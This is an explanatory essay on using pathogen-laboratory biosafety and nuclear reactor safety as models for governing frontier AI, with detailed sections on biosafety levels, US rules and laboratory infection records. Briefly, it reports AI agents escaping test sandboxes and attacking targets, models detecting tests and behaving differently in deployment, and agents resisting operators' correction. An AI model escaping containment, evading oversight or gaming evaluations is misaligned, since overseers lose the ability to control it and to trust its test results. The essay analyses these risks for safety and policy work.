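# Biosafety Containment and Nuclear Reactor Safety as Models for Governing Advanced AI

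## Why are AI developers compared to pathogen laboratories and nuclear reactors?

Biosafety is the set of practices, equipment and building features that laboratories use to protect their staff and the public from dangerous germs. Nuclear reactor safety similarly protects people from releases of radioactive material at power plants. Accidents in both fields are rare but can be catastrophic, and over decades both have developed barriers, emergency procedures, ways of estimating risk, and regulators. In the 2020s, a growing number of researchers, policymakers and AI company employees have proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems adopt some of these measures.

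One such proposal came in October 2026 from David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. Robinson explained his departure in an essay, summarised in Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wanted the leading AI companies to adopt the redundant safeguards and slow planning of the aviation and nuclear industries, so that an ordinary human mistake "does not open a door to disaster." Bhardwaj's opinion piece for Live Science, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommends the nuclear industry as a model for AI companies.

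Robinson complained that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error." He thinks this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That same week, the company shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. That decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't really answer Robinson, who was asking what happens when one person or one test gets something wrong and there is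 no other safeguard.

### What could go wrong with frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that develop them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a frontier model is one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. Under the looser definition, a frontier model may or may not be dangerous. Many of the newer worries are about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. They run code, use websites, send messages, and continue for many steps with little supervision.

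People who make the comparison have several harms in mind. One is misuse, where somebody deliberately uses a model to hurt others. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and the spread of false information. Another is accidents. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a hospital's records. A third is loss of control, where an agent pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot correct or stop it. Robinson pointed to recent cases. Japan Today reports that since the start of summer 2026, AI agents had escaped the controlled environments meant to hold them and attacked a variety of targets. One of the failures Robinson cited happened at OpenAI during testing.

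Biosafety and reactor safety deal mainly with accidents. Specialists in both fields treat theft and sabotage as a separate subject, security, which has its own guards, locks and background checks. So even AI rules that copied reactor safety perfectly would not address much of AI misuse.

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Smallpox virus in a locked freezer is a terrible hazard but a fairly small risk, as long as the freezer works and the people around it do their jobs. Containment means the barriers and working practices that keep a hazard inside a defined space, such as the locked freezer or the thick concrete building around a reactor. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a sandbox, a computing environment with limited or no access to the outside.

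The two industries match different features of AI. A pathogen copies itself, and nobody can recall it after it has spread. A trained AI model raises a similar problem because it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run. AI resembles a reactor in that people run it because they want what it produces, and its operators need to be able to stop it quickly. Reactors do not copy themselves, however, so the laboratory is the closer comparison for the problem of copying. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who compare AI chips to uranium but find no direct nuclear parallel for the release of model weights.

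The hazards of AI change faster than those of pathogens or nuclear reactors. Ebola virus stored in a freezer changes little from year to year, and a reactor design can stay in service for decades. But last year's most capable AI model has already been surpassed, and its successor may be able to do things that nobody planned safeguards for.

### Tail risk

AI developers are compared to pathogen laboratories and nuclear reactors, rather than to car makers or toy companies, because of tail risk, which is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and very harmful. This kind of risk is hard to see from averages or everyday experience.

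Imagine a country with coal mines that kill 100 people every year, without fail. It also has one industrial plant that, in any given year, has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths per year from the plant is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100

which is exactly the toll of the mines. On paper the two are equally deadly. They look nothing alike to somebody who keeps the records, though. After fifty years the mines have killed 5,000 people, and the government knows the death rate very well. It can bring in a new safety rule and see within a year or two whether the number falls.

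The plant has about a 99.5% chance (0.9999^50) of getting through the same fifty years without an accident, so its record will almost certainly show zero deaths. A single accident would bring the average over the period to 20,000 deaths a year, so no fifty-year record can show the true average of 100.

Suppose the engineers were wrong by a factor of ten, and the real chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 per year. The plant would then cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as the mines. It would still have about a 95% chance of running for fifty years without an accident, compared with 99.5% if the engineers were right. Fifty years without an accident is therefore almost no evidence about which estimate is correct. Ruling out a yearly chance worse than 1 in 10,000 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without an accident.

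Trial and error is a poor way to manage tail risks. It works well for chatbots that give wrong answers, because wrong answers are common, easy to see and do little harm, and a company can fix them in the next version. The owners of a nuclear plant could rely on the same method for a lifetime, see nothing go wrong, and reasonably but falsely conclude that they were good at safety.

The example has two limits. It treats the accident as all or nothing, but real disasters often follow smaller failures of the same type, which do provide information. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 may be such failures. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also invented. There is no agreed number for frontier AI, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten wouldn't call it a "tail" risk. That person would want even stronger safeguards, so the disagreement doesn't weaken the case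 for looking at industries that must prevent their worst accidents rather than learn from them.

### What there is to borrow

People who say that AI companies should be more like nuclear plants can mean different things. They may mean physical barriers and shutdown systems, such as sealed rooms, containment buildings, and the control rods that stop a chain reaction. They may mean the methods engineers use to work out how a series of small failures could add up to a large one and how often to expect it. Or they may mean institutions, such as regulators, licences, inspections, accident reporting and rules about who pays for damage.

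An analogy can hold for one safety practice and fail for another. Accident reporting requires little physical resemblance between the two technologies, because an operator can record a near miss and report it whether it involves a reactor or an AI model. Emergency shutdown depends much more on the physical details. Control rods work because the whole chain reaction is in one place, while an AI model may have copies running on someone else's computers.

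Robinson raised the problem that AI models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, which complicates methods of analysis. A valve that passes a test might still fail a year later, but neither valves nor viruses change their behavior because they detect a test. Much of reactor engineering assumes that test results show how a component will behave in use, and that assumption needs separate evidence for AI.

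News coverage of Robinson's essay conflated two of these meanings. Chen (2026) put regulation in the headline, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*. But in the passages that news reports quote, Robinson asked AI companies to operate like nuclear plants, with backup layers and "careful, time-consuming planning," which they could do without any new law. Around the same time, after a meeting at the White House, top AI executives said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts, which Japan Today describes as self-regulation in place of government rules. They were offering some of the practices of a high-hazard industry without its regulator. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had taken a similar approach in 2023, when it loosely modelled its own safety levels on those of biology laboratories. Other proposals go further and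 would have governments license frontier AI.

### Reactors are not bombs

Debates about AI often mix up nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons, which have very different safety problems. A power reactor keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate to make heat. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little of the easily split form of uranium to explode like a bomb, and the main danger is that the fuel accidentally overheats and releases radioactive material. A nuclear weapon causes mass destruction when it works correctly, so governing weapons is mostly about who has them, who decides to use them, and how rival states can restrain each other. The confusion is understandable, partly because one United Nations-linked body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), both issues safety standards for power plants and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

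AI company leaders have mostly compared AI to nuclear weapons. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war," according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

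Scholars have leaned the same way. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on the nuclear domain to learn something about governing AI, and ended up with 43 of them in four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology, especially the years around the Second World War when scientists first tried to control or prevent the bomb.
- International security and strategy, including technology races and deterrence.
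- International institutions and agreements, with a long argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA.
- Domestic safety regulation, which draws on nuclear power along with aviation, medicines and finance.

Reactor safety belongs to the last of these, which Hatz describes as relatively new and "quite optimistic." Writers in this group propose that developers should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, that a single outside body should have a clear mandate to oversee developers, and that companies should decide ahead of time which incidents they must report. Some also look at nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for damage, caps its liability and requires insurance.

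The standard objection is that AI is too different from nuclear technology. AI is software and hard to inspect, it develops very fast, private companies lead it, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because the history can help even if a policy does not transfer.

AI governance can borrow vocabulary from the nuclear field. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Nuclear history also offers a warning that an AI plan could be rejected if it freezes one country's lead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international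 organisation, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Finally, Hatz thinks the old proposals make ambitious ones easier to discuss today. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, which makes international control of AI computing power at least a respectable subject.

The point about warnings seems right, since a plan can be worth studying because it failed. Borrowing vocabulary is riskier, because words like "deterrence" imply that rivals can see and threaten each other. The review also has a selection effect. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so an author who simply dismissed the comparison would probably not be among the 43.

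Several of the standard objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons also have less force against the comparison with reactors. Private companies run many reactors. Checking on a rival state's secret programme is very hard, but a national regulator can have a legal right to enter and inspect plants in its own country. The speed of AI and the difficulty of seeing inside a model remain serious problems for either comparison.

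Gibbons, writing in the national security magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, argues that comparing AI to weapons is misdirecting AI policy. Such comparisons have reached the US government. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

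She finds the analogy partly helpful on command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually affects millions of people. In both cases, the public has reason to worry about one person having so much responsibility. But a missile does harm directly, within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously at scale. Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to a public release.

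Another problem with the Manhattan Project comparison is that the project was a wartime effort to get a weapon first, so a government that takes it as a model will ask how to go faster. Thinking of a power plant will instead lead it to ask whether an AI system is safe to switch on. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. This fits the reactor comparison, since reactor regulators work at the national level.

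Still, the point about release also weakens the reactor comparison. A power company sells electricity but keeps the reactor behind a fence, whereas an AI company sells access to the model's abilities, and some companies publish the weights for anyone to download. The comparisons with reactors and pathogen laboratories are therefore stronger while a model is still in development and runs only on machines its developer controls.

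## How do biosafety levels work?

Laboratories that handle microbes or toxins follow one of four sets of precautions, called biosafety levels, which run from BSL-1 for harmless microbes to BSL-4 for viruses such as Ebola. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks the levels in its *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria* by how much they protect staff, the environment and the community.

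### Asilomar and the first guidelines

The American system grew out of concern about experiments that had not yet hurt anybody. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected someone. In 1974, Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary pause on some of these experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

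They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. They also wanted researchers to use weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. NIH (2025) still describes those guidelines as the foundation of much of today's system. In 1984 CDC and NIH published a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which set out BSL-1 to BSL-4 for infectious germs in general.

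The scientists at Asilomar had no accident statistics for recombinant DNA, so they started cautiously. NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. Graded containment can therefore begin before anyone has a good estimate of the risk. This is encouraging for AI, although the biologists had the advantage of a hazard that changed slowly enough to study.

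The manual's fifth edition came out in 2009, and the current sixth edition in 2020. The only later change on CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* page is a letter about service animals in laboratories. According to Potts's slides about the revision, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, work on the new edition began in mid-2015, and the agencies revise the manual when they see a need rather than reviewing it continuously.

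### The four levels

Each level includes the precautions of the levels below it, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety specialists.

**BSL-1** is for well-understood organisms that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, such as baker's yeast and the harmless strains of *E. coli* that students use. Vanderbilt University's *Additional Practices & Facility Requirements for BSL-2 Activities* (2025), which reproduces the manual's criteria, requires staff to wash their hands, keep food out of the laboratory, disinfect their benches, and never suck liquid into a pipette by mouth. They wear coats and gloves, plus eye protection if something might splash. The room needs a door, a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean. Staff can usually work on an open bench.

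**BSL-2** is for germs that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk to staff and the environment. Examples are hepatitis B virus and the bacterium that causes whooping cough, both of which have vaccines. The supervisor controls who enters during work, checks that staff are competent, and offers them any relevant vaccines. The laboratory has self-closing doors, and staff do not take their laboratory coats home.

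The most important piece of equipment at this level is the biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with a fan that draws air in through the front opening, away from the worker's face, and a filter that cleans the air on its way out. Staff use it for jobs such as blending and shaking, which can create an aerosol, a mist of particles small enough to float in the air and reach the lungs. BSL-2 has no specific ventilation requirements for the room, so the cabinet is the main protection against aerosols.

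**BSL-3** is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. People usually catch *Brucella* bacteria from livestock, but they can also be infected through the air. CDC and NIH's *Agent Summary Statements* mention infections among laboratory staff who had sniffed their cultures, and 10 to 100 of the bacteria are enough to infect a laboratory animal.

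At BSL-3, staff open containers of live germs only inside a biosafety cabinet. They may also wear respirators and two pairs of gloves. The building is also part of the protection. People enter through two self-closing doors in a row, and fans keep air moving from the corridor into the laboratory so that germs that escape from a cabinet don't drift into the rest of the building. ABSA International notes that the sixth edition clarified the requirement to test these facilities every year.

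**BSL-4** is for dangerous and exotic germs that can infect laboratory staff through the air, often kill the people they infect, and have no vaccine or treatment. It also covers related germs whose ability to spread is still unknown. Nipah virus killed about 40% of the people who fell ill in a 1998–1999 outbreak in Malaysia and Singapore, and there is still no vaccine for people. Ebola virus stays at BSL-4 even though a vaccine now exists. Staff change their clothes before entering, inspect the containment and life-support systems every day, and shower before leaving.

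### How the barriers at BSL-4 work together

BSL-4 laboratories separate people from the germs in two main ways. In a cabinet laboratory, the germs stay in a gas-tight box, and workers reach into it through heavy gloves attached to its wall. In a suit laboratory, workers wear full-body suits with their own air supply and handle the germs in ordinary biosafety cabinets.

A suit laboratory depends on two differences in air pressure. The pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so if a glove tears, clean air blows out through the hole and makes it hard for a virus to get in. The pressure is lower in the room than in the rest of the building, so a small leak in the wall draws air inwards. Airlocks with airtight doors preserve this difference when people come and go. The walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell, which limits leaks and lets staff fill the whole room with disinfectant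 gas.

The fans that keep the pressure low have to send the air somewhere. They push it through high-efficiency filters, each of which stops at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, roughly the hardest size to catch. BSL-4 suit laboratories use two of these filters in a row. If both are intact, the share of such particles that gets through is at most

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009

or about one in 11 million. A torn filter or a bad seal would let through far more than this, so laboratories test the filters at least once a year.

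Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a machine that kills germs with hot, pressurised steam. The autoclave has one door inside the laboratory and another outside, and a lock prevents anyone from opening both at once. Liquid waste is treated with heat or chemicals before it reaches the sewer. A worker leaving in a suit first showers in disinfectant, then takes off the suit and has an ordinary shower.

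Suppose a tube of Nipah virus breaks inside a biosafety cabinet. To infect the worker, the virus has to get out of the cabinet and through the suit. To reach the street through the air, it has to get out of the cabinet and then either pass through the exhaust filters or leak out of the room against the airflow. One broken part is usually not enough to cause an infection.

But these layers give much less protection if a single fault can disable several of them. A power cut could stop both the exhaust fans and the suits' air supply, so BSL-4 laboratories have emergency power and reserve breathing air. If the exhaust fans fail, the controls also shut off the fans that blow air into the room, because otherwise the pressure would rise and push contaminated air out.

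The barriers are weakest against needles and bites. A needle can go through a suit and put the virus directly into a worker's blood, and the worker can then carry it out through every shower and airlock. The rules on sharp objects are therefore at least as important at BSL-4 as at BSL-1, and the laboratory depends on workers to report accidents immediately, even if they were at fault.

### Why one virus can need several levels

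Microbiologists also sort germs into four risk groups, which are easy to confuse with the four biosafety levels. Risk groups are based on how ill a germ makes people, how it spreads, how much of it causes an infection, and whether there is a vaccine or treatment, whereas biosafety levels describe the precautions in the laboratory. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) points out that work with a Risk Group 3 germ often belongs at BSL-3 but can need a higher or lower level, depending on what researchers do with the germ and how they have modified it. For example, HIV is in Risk Group 3, but hospital laboratories test blood for it at BSL-2.

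An agent's risk group can also change. NIH (2024) moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus from Risk Group 3 to Risk Group 2.

To choose a level, a laboratory does a risk assessment, for which the sixth edition of the manual has six steps:

1. Identify the hazards of the organism.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure, such as needles, animals or aerosols.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
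4. Review the plan with a biosafety specialist and the institution's safety committee.
5. Check that the staff have the right skills and that the equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

Hantaviruses show how much the procedure matters. Rodents carry these viruses, some of which cause a severe and often fatal lung disease in people. The table gives the CDC and NIH recommendations. "ABSL" stands for animal biosafety level, a parallel set of four levels for work with live animals.

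| Work with hantaviruses | Recommended containment |
|---|---|
| Testing blood serum from a patient | BSL-2 |
| Handling tissue from rodents that may carry the virus | BSL-2 laboratory with BSL-3 practices |
| Growing and purifying the virus in cell culture | BSL-3 |
| Infecting rodents of a kind that can stay infected for a long time | ABSL-4 |
| Housing infected rodents of a species known not to excrete the virus | ABSL-2 |

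A sample of a patient's serum is small, and testing it creates little aerosol if the staff are careful. Growing the virus produces far more of it, so an accident could expose someone to a much larger dose. Infected rodents pose a greater risk still because staff cannot stop them from excreting the virus in their urine, which can get into the air when the animals move around in their bedding. If the animals do not excrete the virus, the recommended biosafety level is two levels lower.

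The hantavirus entry sets no separate level for experiments that deliberately spray the virus into the air. A laboratory would have to assess such an experiment itself, and the strict rule for rodents suggests BSL-4 or close to it. Florida State University has a simpler rule for some other viruses, including rabies and HIV. Work starts at BSL-2 and goes up one level if it may create aerosols, involves infected animals or tissue, or uses large quantities of virus.

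A fixed rule for animal work would not suit every germ. For anthrax, CDC and NIH recommend ABSL-2 for infected laboratory rodents but BSL-3 for suspicious powders, because the spores can easily get into the air. All work with Nipah virus requires BSL-4, including tests on samples from patients who may have the disease.

AI developers must similarly decide whether safeguards should depend on what a model can do or on what people use it for. The same model might only answer questions in one product and control a company's computers in another.

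Risk assessment is harder for an organism that did not exist before. NIH has proposed that researchers who combine genes from several sources should consider the risk group of each source, what the genes do, and whether they could be more dangerous together than apart. Researchers would first assume that every gene works as it did in its original host. If a new organism has no risk group or recommended level, the institution would have to ask NIH for one before starting the work.

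### What American laboratories have to do

The US manual is advice, so laboratories do not automatically break the law by ignoring it. In the foreword to the sixth edition, CDC says the manual is not meant to be a regulation, although some people may use it as one. CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories 5th Edition* (2009) says that laws and regulations have sometimes made the guidance compulsory.

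Universities have to follow biosafety rules mainly as a condition of government funding. An institution that receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the NIH guidelines for all such research, including projects that somebody else funds. It needs an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom must have no other connection to the institution. The committee reviews experiments and sets their containment levels. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to publish the committee's meeting minutes, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding.

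These conditions leave two large gaps. The NIH guidelines don't cover a private company that takes no NIH money, although general workplace safety law still applies to it. They also cover only work that involves genetic modification, so they don't apply to a university that grows an ordinary strain of tuberculosis, even though they may apply to one that adds a gene to a much milder germ.

In August 2026, NIH proposed to close the second gap with a new policy that would replace the guidelines. According to a table of the changes in NIH (2026), the policy would cover natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that can cause fatal brain disease). It would no longer cover research on genetically modified plants. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk work, such as research on natural germs in Risk Group 2. Each institution would have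 to give NIH a written assurance that it will comply, and NIH would have to approve a new one at least every four years.

The public could comment until October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the existing guidelines still apply. It would still not cover private laboratories without NIH funding, though NIH encourages them to follow the same principles.

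The select agent rules are law and apply no matter who pays for the research. They cover a list of germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, including anthrax, Nipah virus and three species of *Brucella*. A laboratory must register with CDC or the US Department of Agriculture before it can possess, use or transfer any of them. The government checks the backgrounds of people who will have access, inspectors visit the laboratory, and violations can lead to fines or prison.

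Congress tightened these rules after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Unlike the biosafety levels, the list is meant to guard against theft and misuse as well as accidents, so laboratories must register even for anthrax work that they can do at BSL-2. Each registered laboratory must also have a biosafety plan and should consider the CDC-NIH manual when writing it, which gives the manual some legal weight. A separate federal policy restricts experiments that could make germs more dangerous.

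### Fixed levels or case-by-case precautions

Other countries often put more of this into law. Canada requires a licence for most work with human pathogens, whether the laboratory is public or private. A European Union directive on biological hazards at work, which member states must write into their own laws, links the containment level to the risk group more closely than the American manual does. Work with a Group 3 germ normally needs containment level 3, though employers may leave out some measures for certain germs that do not usually spread through the air, such as HIV.

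The World Health Organization's 2020 manual dropped the four laboratory levels used in earlier editions. WHO concluded that they had led people to think a germ's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level, when the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. Under the new approach, every laboratory meets a set of core requirements, and a risk assessment determines whether it needs "heightened control measures," such as a biosafety cabinet or respirators. A small number of laboratories need "maximum containment measures," which are similar to BSL-4.

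A rural clinic can look for tuberculosis in patients' phlegm under a microscope without a BSL-3 laboratory. Preparing the slide creates little aerosol, so a trained worker can do it safely in a well-ventilated room. If the clinic's managers believe that tuberculosis always requires BSL-3, they may decide that they cannot afford to test anybody, or they may spend their whole budget on a ventilation system that nobody nearby can repair. They could spend that money on training instead. A laboratory that grows large amounts of the bacterium needs much stronger protection.

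The case-by-case approach relies on the judgment of whoever does the assessment. Researchers who want to start an experiment have a reason to conclude that it is safe, and they often have little data on how likely an accident is. Two laboratories could also reach different conclusions about the same work. An inspector can check whether a BSL-3 laboratory has two sets of doors and the right airflow, but it is much harder to check whether a risk assessment was honest and competent. Fixed levels are cruder, but they set a minimum that does not depend on each laboratory's judgment of its own safety.

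The two approaches are closer in practice than they look. CDC describes risk assessment as the core principle of the American manual, and NIH has asked for comments on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point. The main difference arises when a laboratory wants to take fewer precautions than usual. At present, American committees can demand extra precautions but need NIH's permission to lower the containment level of any project. Under the 2026 proposal, they could lower it themselves for germs in Risk Group 2, while the first request for a particular type of work in Risk Groups 3 and 4 would still go to NIH. This seems like a good compromise, because local experts could respond to the details of an experiment but could not waive the strictest precautions without convincing someone outside their institution.

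## How often does biological containment fail, and how have governments responded?

Laboratory workers regularly catch the germs they handle, and every year or two a germ gets out of a laboratory somewhere in the world. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025) found reports of 712 infections for the years 2000 to 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 of the infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, accounted for 227 infections and five deaths.

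*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, reports 309 infections and 16 escapes. The periods covered by the two reviews overlap almost completely, so most of the increase from 309 to 712 infections probably comes from a wider search rather than a sudden rise in accidents.

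Half of the 309 infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. One outbreak, linked to teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states, infected 109 people. Only three infections involved Risk Group 4 germs, but far fewer people work with those, so the low number doesn't show how safe the work is.

Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, which include poor handwashing, inadequate training and the wrong protective equipment. Nearly all the *Salmonella* cases fall into this category, and without them procedural errors explain about 41% of infections. Most of the rest came from needles, spills and unidentified causes.

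### Rates and missing reports

These counts do not give an infection rate, because nobody knows how much laboratory work took place. Canada has better data, because the law requires licensed laboratories to report exposures, meaning incidents in which someone may have come into contact with a germ. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents among 1,052 active licences, or about one for every 15 licences. The incidents affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones.

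Most laboratory exposures do no lasting harm. Between 2016 and 2024, 1,058 people in Canada had a reported exposure, and 36 of them (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection or a blood test that suggested one (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*).

The United States has figures for laboratories registered to work with select agents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had approval to work with select agents in 2010. If that number was typical of the period, the infection rate was roughly

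11 ÷ (7 × 10,639) ≈ 0.00015

or one infection for every 6,800 approved workers per year. The rate for people who handle the germs every day would be higher, since some approved workers rarely do.

These rates are probably too low. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* found that few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Of the 309 infections Blacksell and colleagues identified, 238 were in the United States, probably mainly because American laboratories report a larger share of their accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that the published case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents, and a worker who does so may fear losing a job or a grant.

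Some workers also don't know that they have had an accident. In Canada, 11 of the 36 infected people could not say how the germ had reached them. Seven of the 12 people who reported swallowing a germ became infected, compared with six of the 663 who reported inhaling one. It seems likely that people who swallow a germ by accident only find out when they fall ill, though swallowing germs may also be more dangerous than inhaling them. And a technician who catches tuberculosis or COVID-19 could have caught it outside the lab.

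Low reported incident rates are hard to interpret. Between 2016 and 2023, private companies in Canada reported an average of 11.5 exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences, while government public health laboratories reported 165. The companies may be more careful, do less work with live germs, or report a smaller share of their incidents.

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would make the American record of laboratory incidents more complete by requiring the institutions NIH funds to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and any suspected laboratory infection.

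### Four escapes

SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, escaped from three laboratories in 2003 and 2004 because of mistakes by staff. The main epidemic had ended in July 2003. That August, a student in Singapore who was studying West Nile virus fell ill because the sample also contained SARS virus. In December, a researcher in Taiwan cleaned up leaked waste without proper protection. In Beijing the following spring, staff wrongly believed they had killed some of the virus, so they moved it from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one and worked on it there.

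The student in Singapore and the researcher in Taiwan infected nobody else. In Beijing, a researcher infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus on. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases and 747 people exposed. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the Singapore and Beijing infections came from BSL-3 laboratories and the Taiwan infection from a BSL-4 laboratory. The best equipment did not protect someone who used it improperly, and filters and airlocks could not contain virus that staff carried out themselves.

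Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case in the world. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory, and the building may have failed to contain the virus. Parker died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself while Parker was in hospital.

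A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct to a room that Parker used, and that staff had handled the virus outside safety cabinets. But when the government prosecuted the university, experts disputed the duct theory and the court acquitted the university, so nobody knows for certain how the virus reached her. Countries later destroyed their remaining smallpox stocks or sent them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and Russia. This left fewer places where containment could fail, which helps regardless of how the virus reached Parker.

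In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth disease virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs, leaked from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, where a government research institute and a vaccine company both worked with it. Waste water that could still contain live virus ran through old, damaged pipes to a final treatment plant, and virus escaped into the soil before reaching the plant. Vehicles probably carried contaminated mud off the site, and the disease reached eight farms.

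The largest of the four escapes happened in 2019 at a factory in Lanzhou, China, that was growing *Brucella* bacteria to make an animal vaccine. The factory treated its waste gas with expired disinfectant, so live bacteria escaped in the exhaust and the wind carried them over the neighbourhood. Blacksell and colleagues report 10,528 infections, nearly fifteen times the 712 laboratory infections that Dhawan and colleagues found over 25 years. This is a clear example of tail risk, because an estimate of the harm from biological accidents based on data up to 2018 would have missed most of it.

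The Lanzhou accident involved failures of both people and equipment, since someone kept using the old disinfectant and nobody noticed that the exhaust treatment had stopped working. This combination seems to be common. Canadian laboratories cited an average of 2.35 root causes per exposure incident in 2024, with human factors cited in 62% of incidents and equipment in 34%. One mistake can defeat both a safeguard and the check on it if the same person is responsible for both.

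Official assessments of the origin of COVID-19 remain divided. The World Health Organization's advisory group said in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured spread from animals but could not rule out a laboratory accident. US intelligence agencies disagree with one another and mostly have low confidence in their conclusions.

### Could a laboratory accident start a pandemic?

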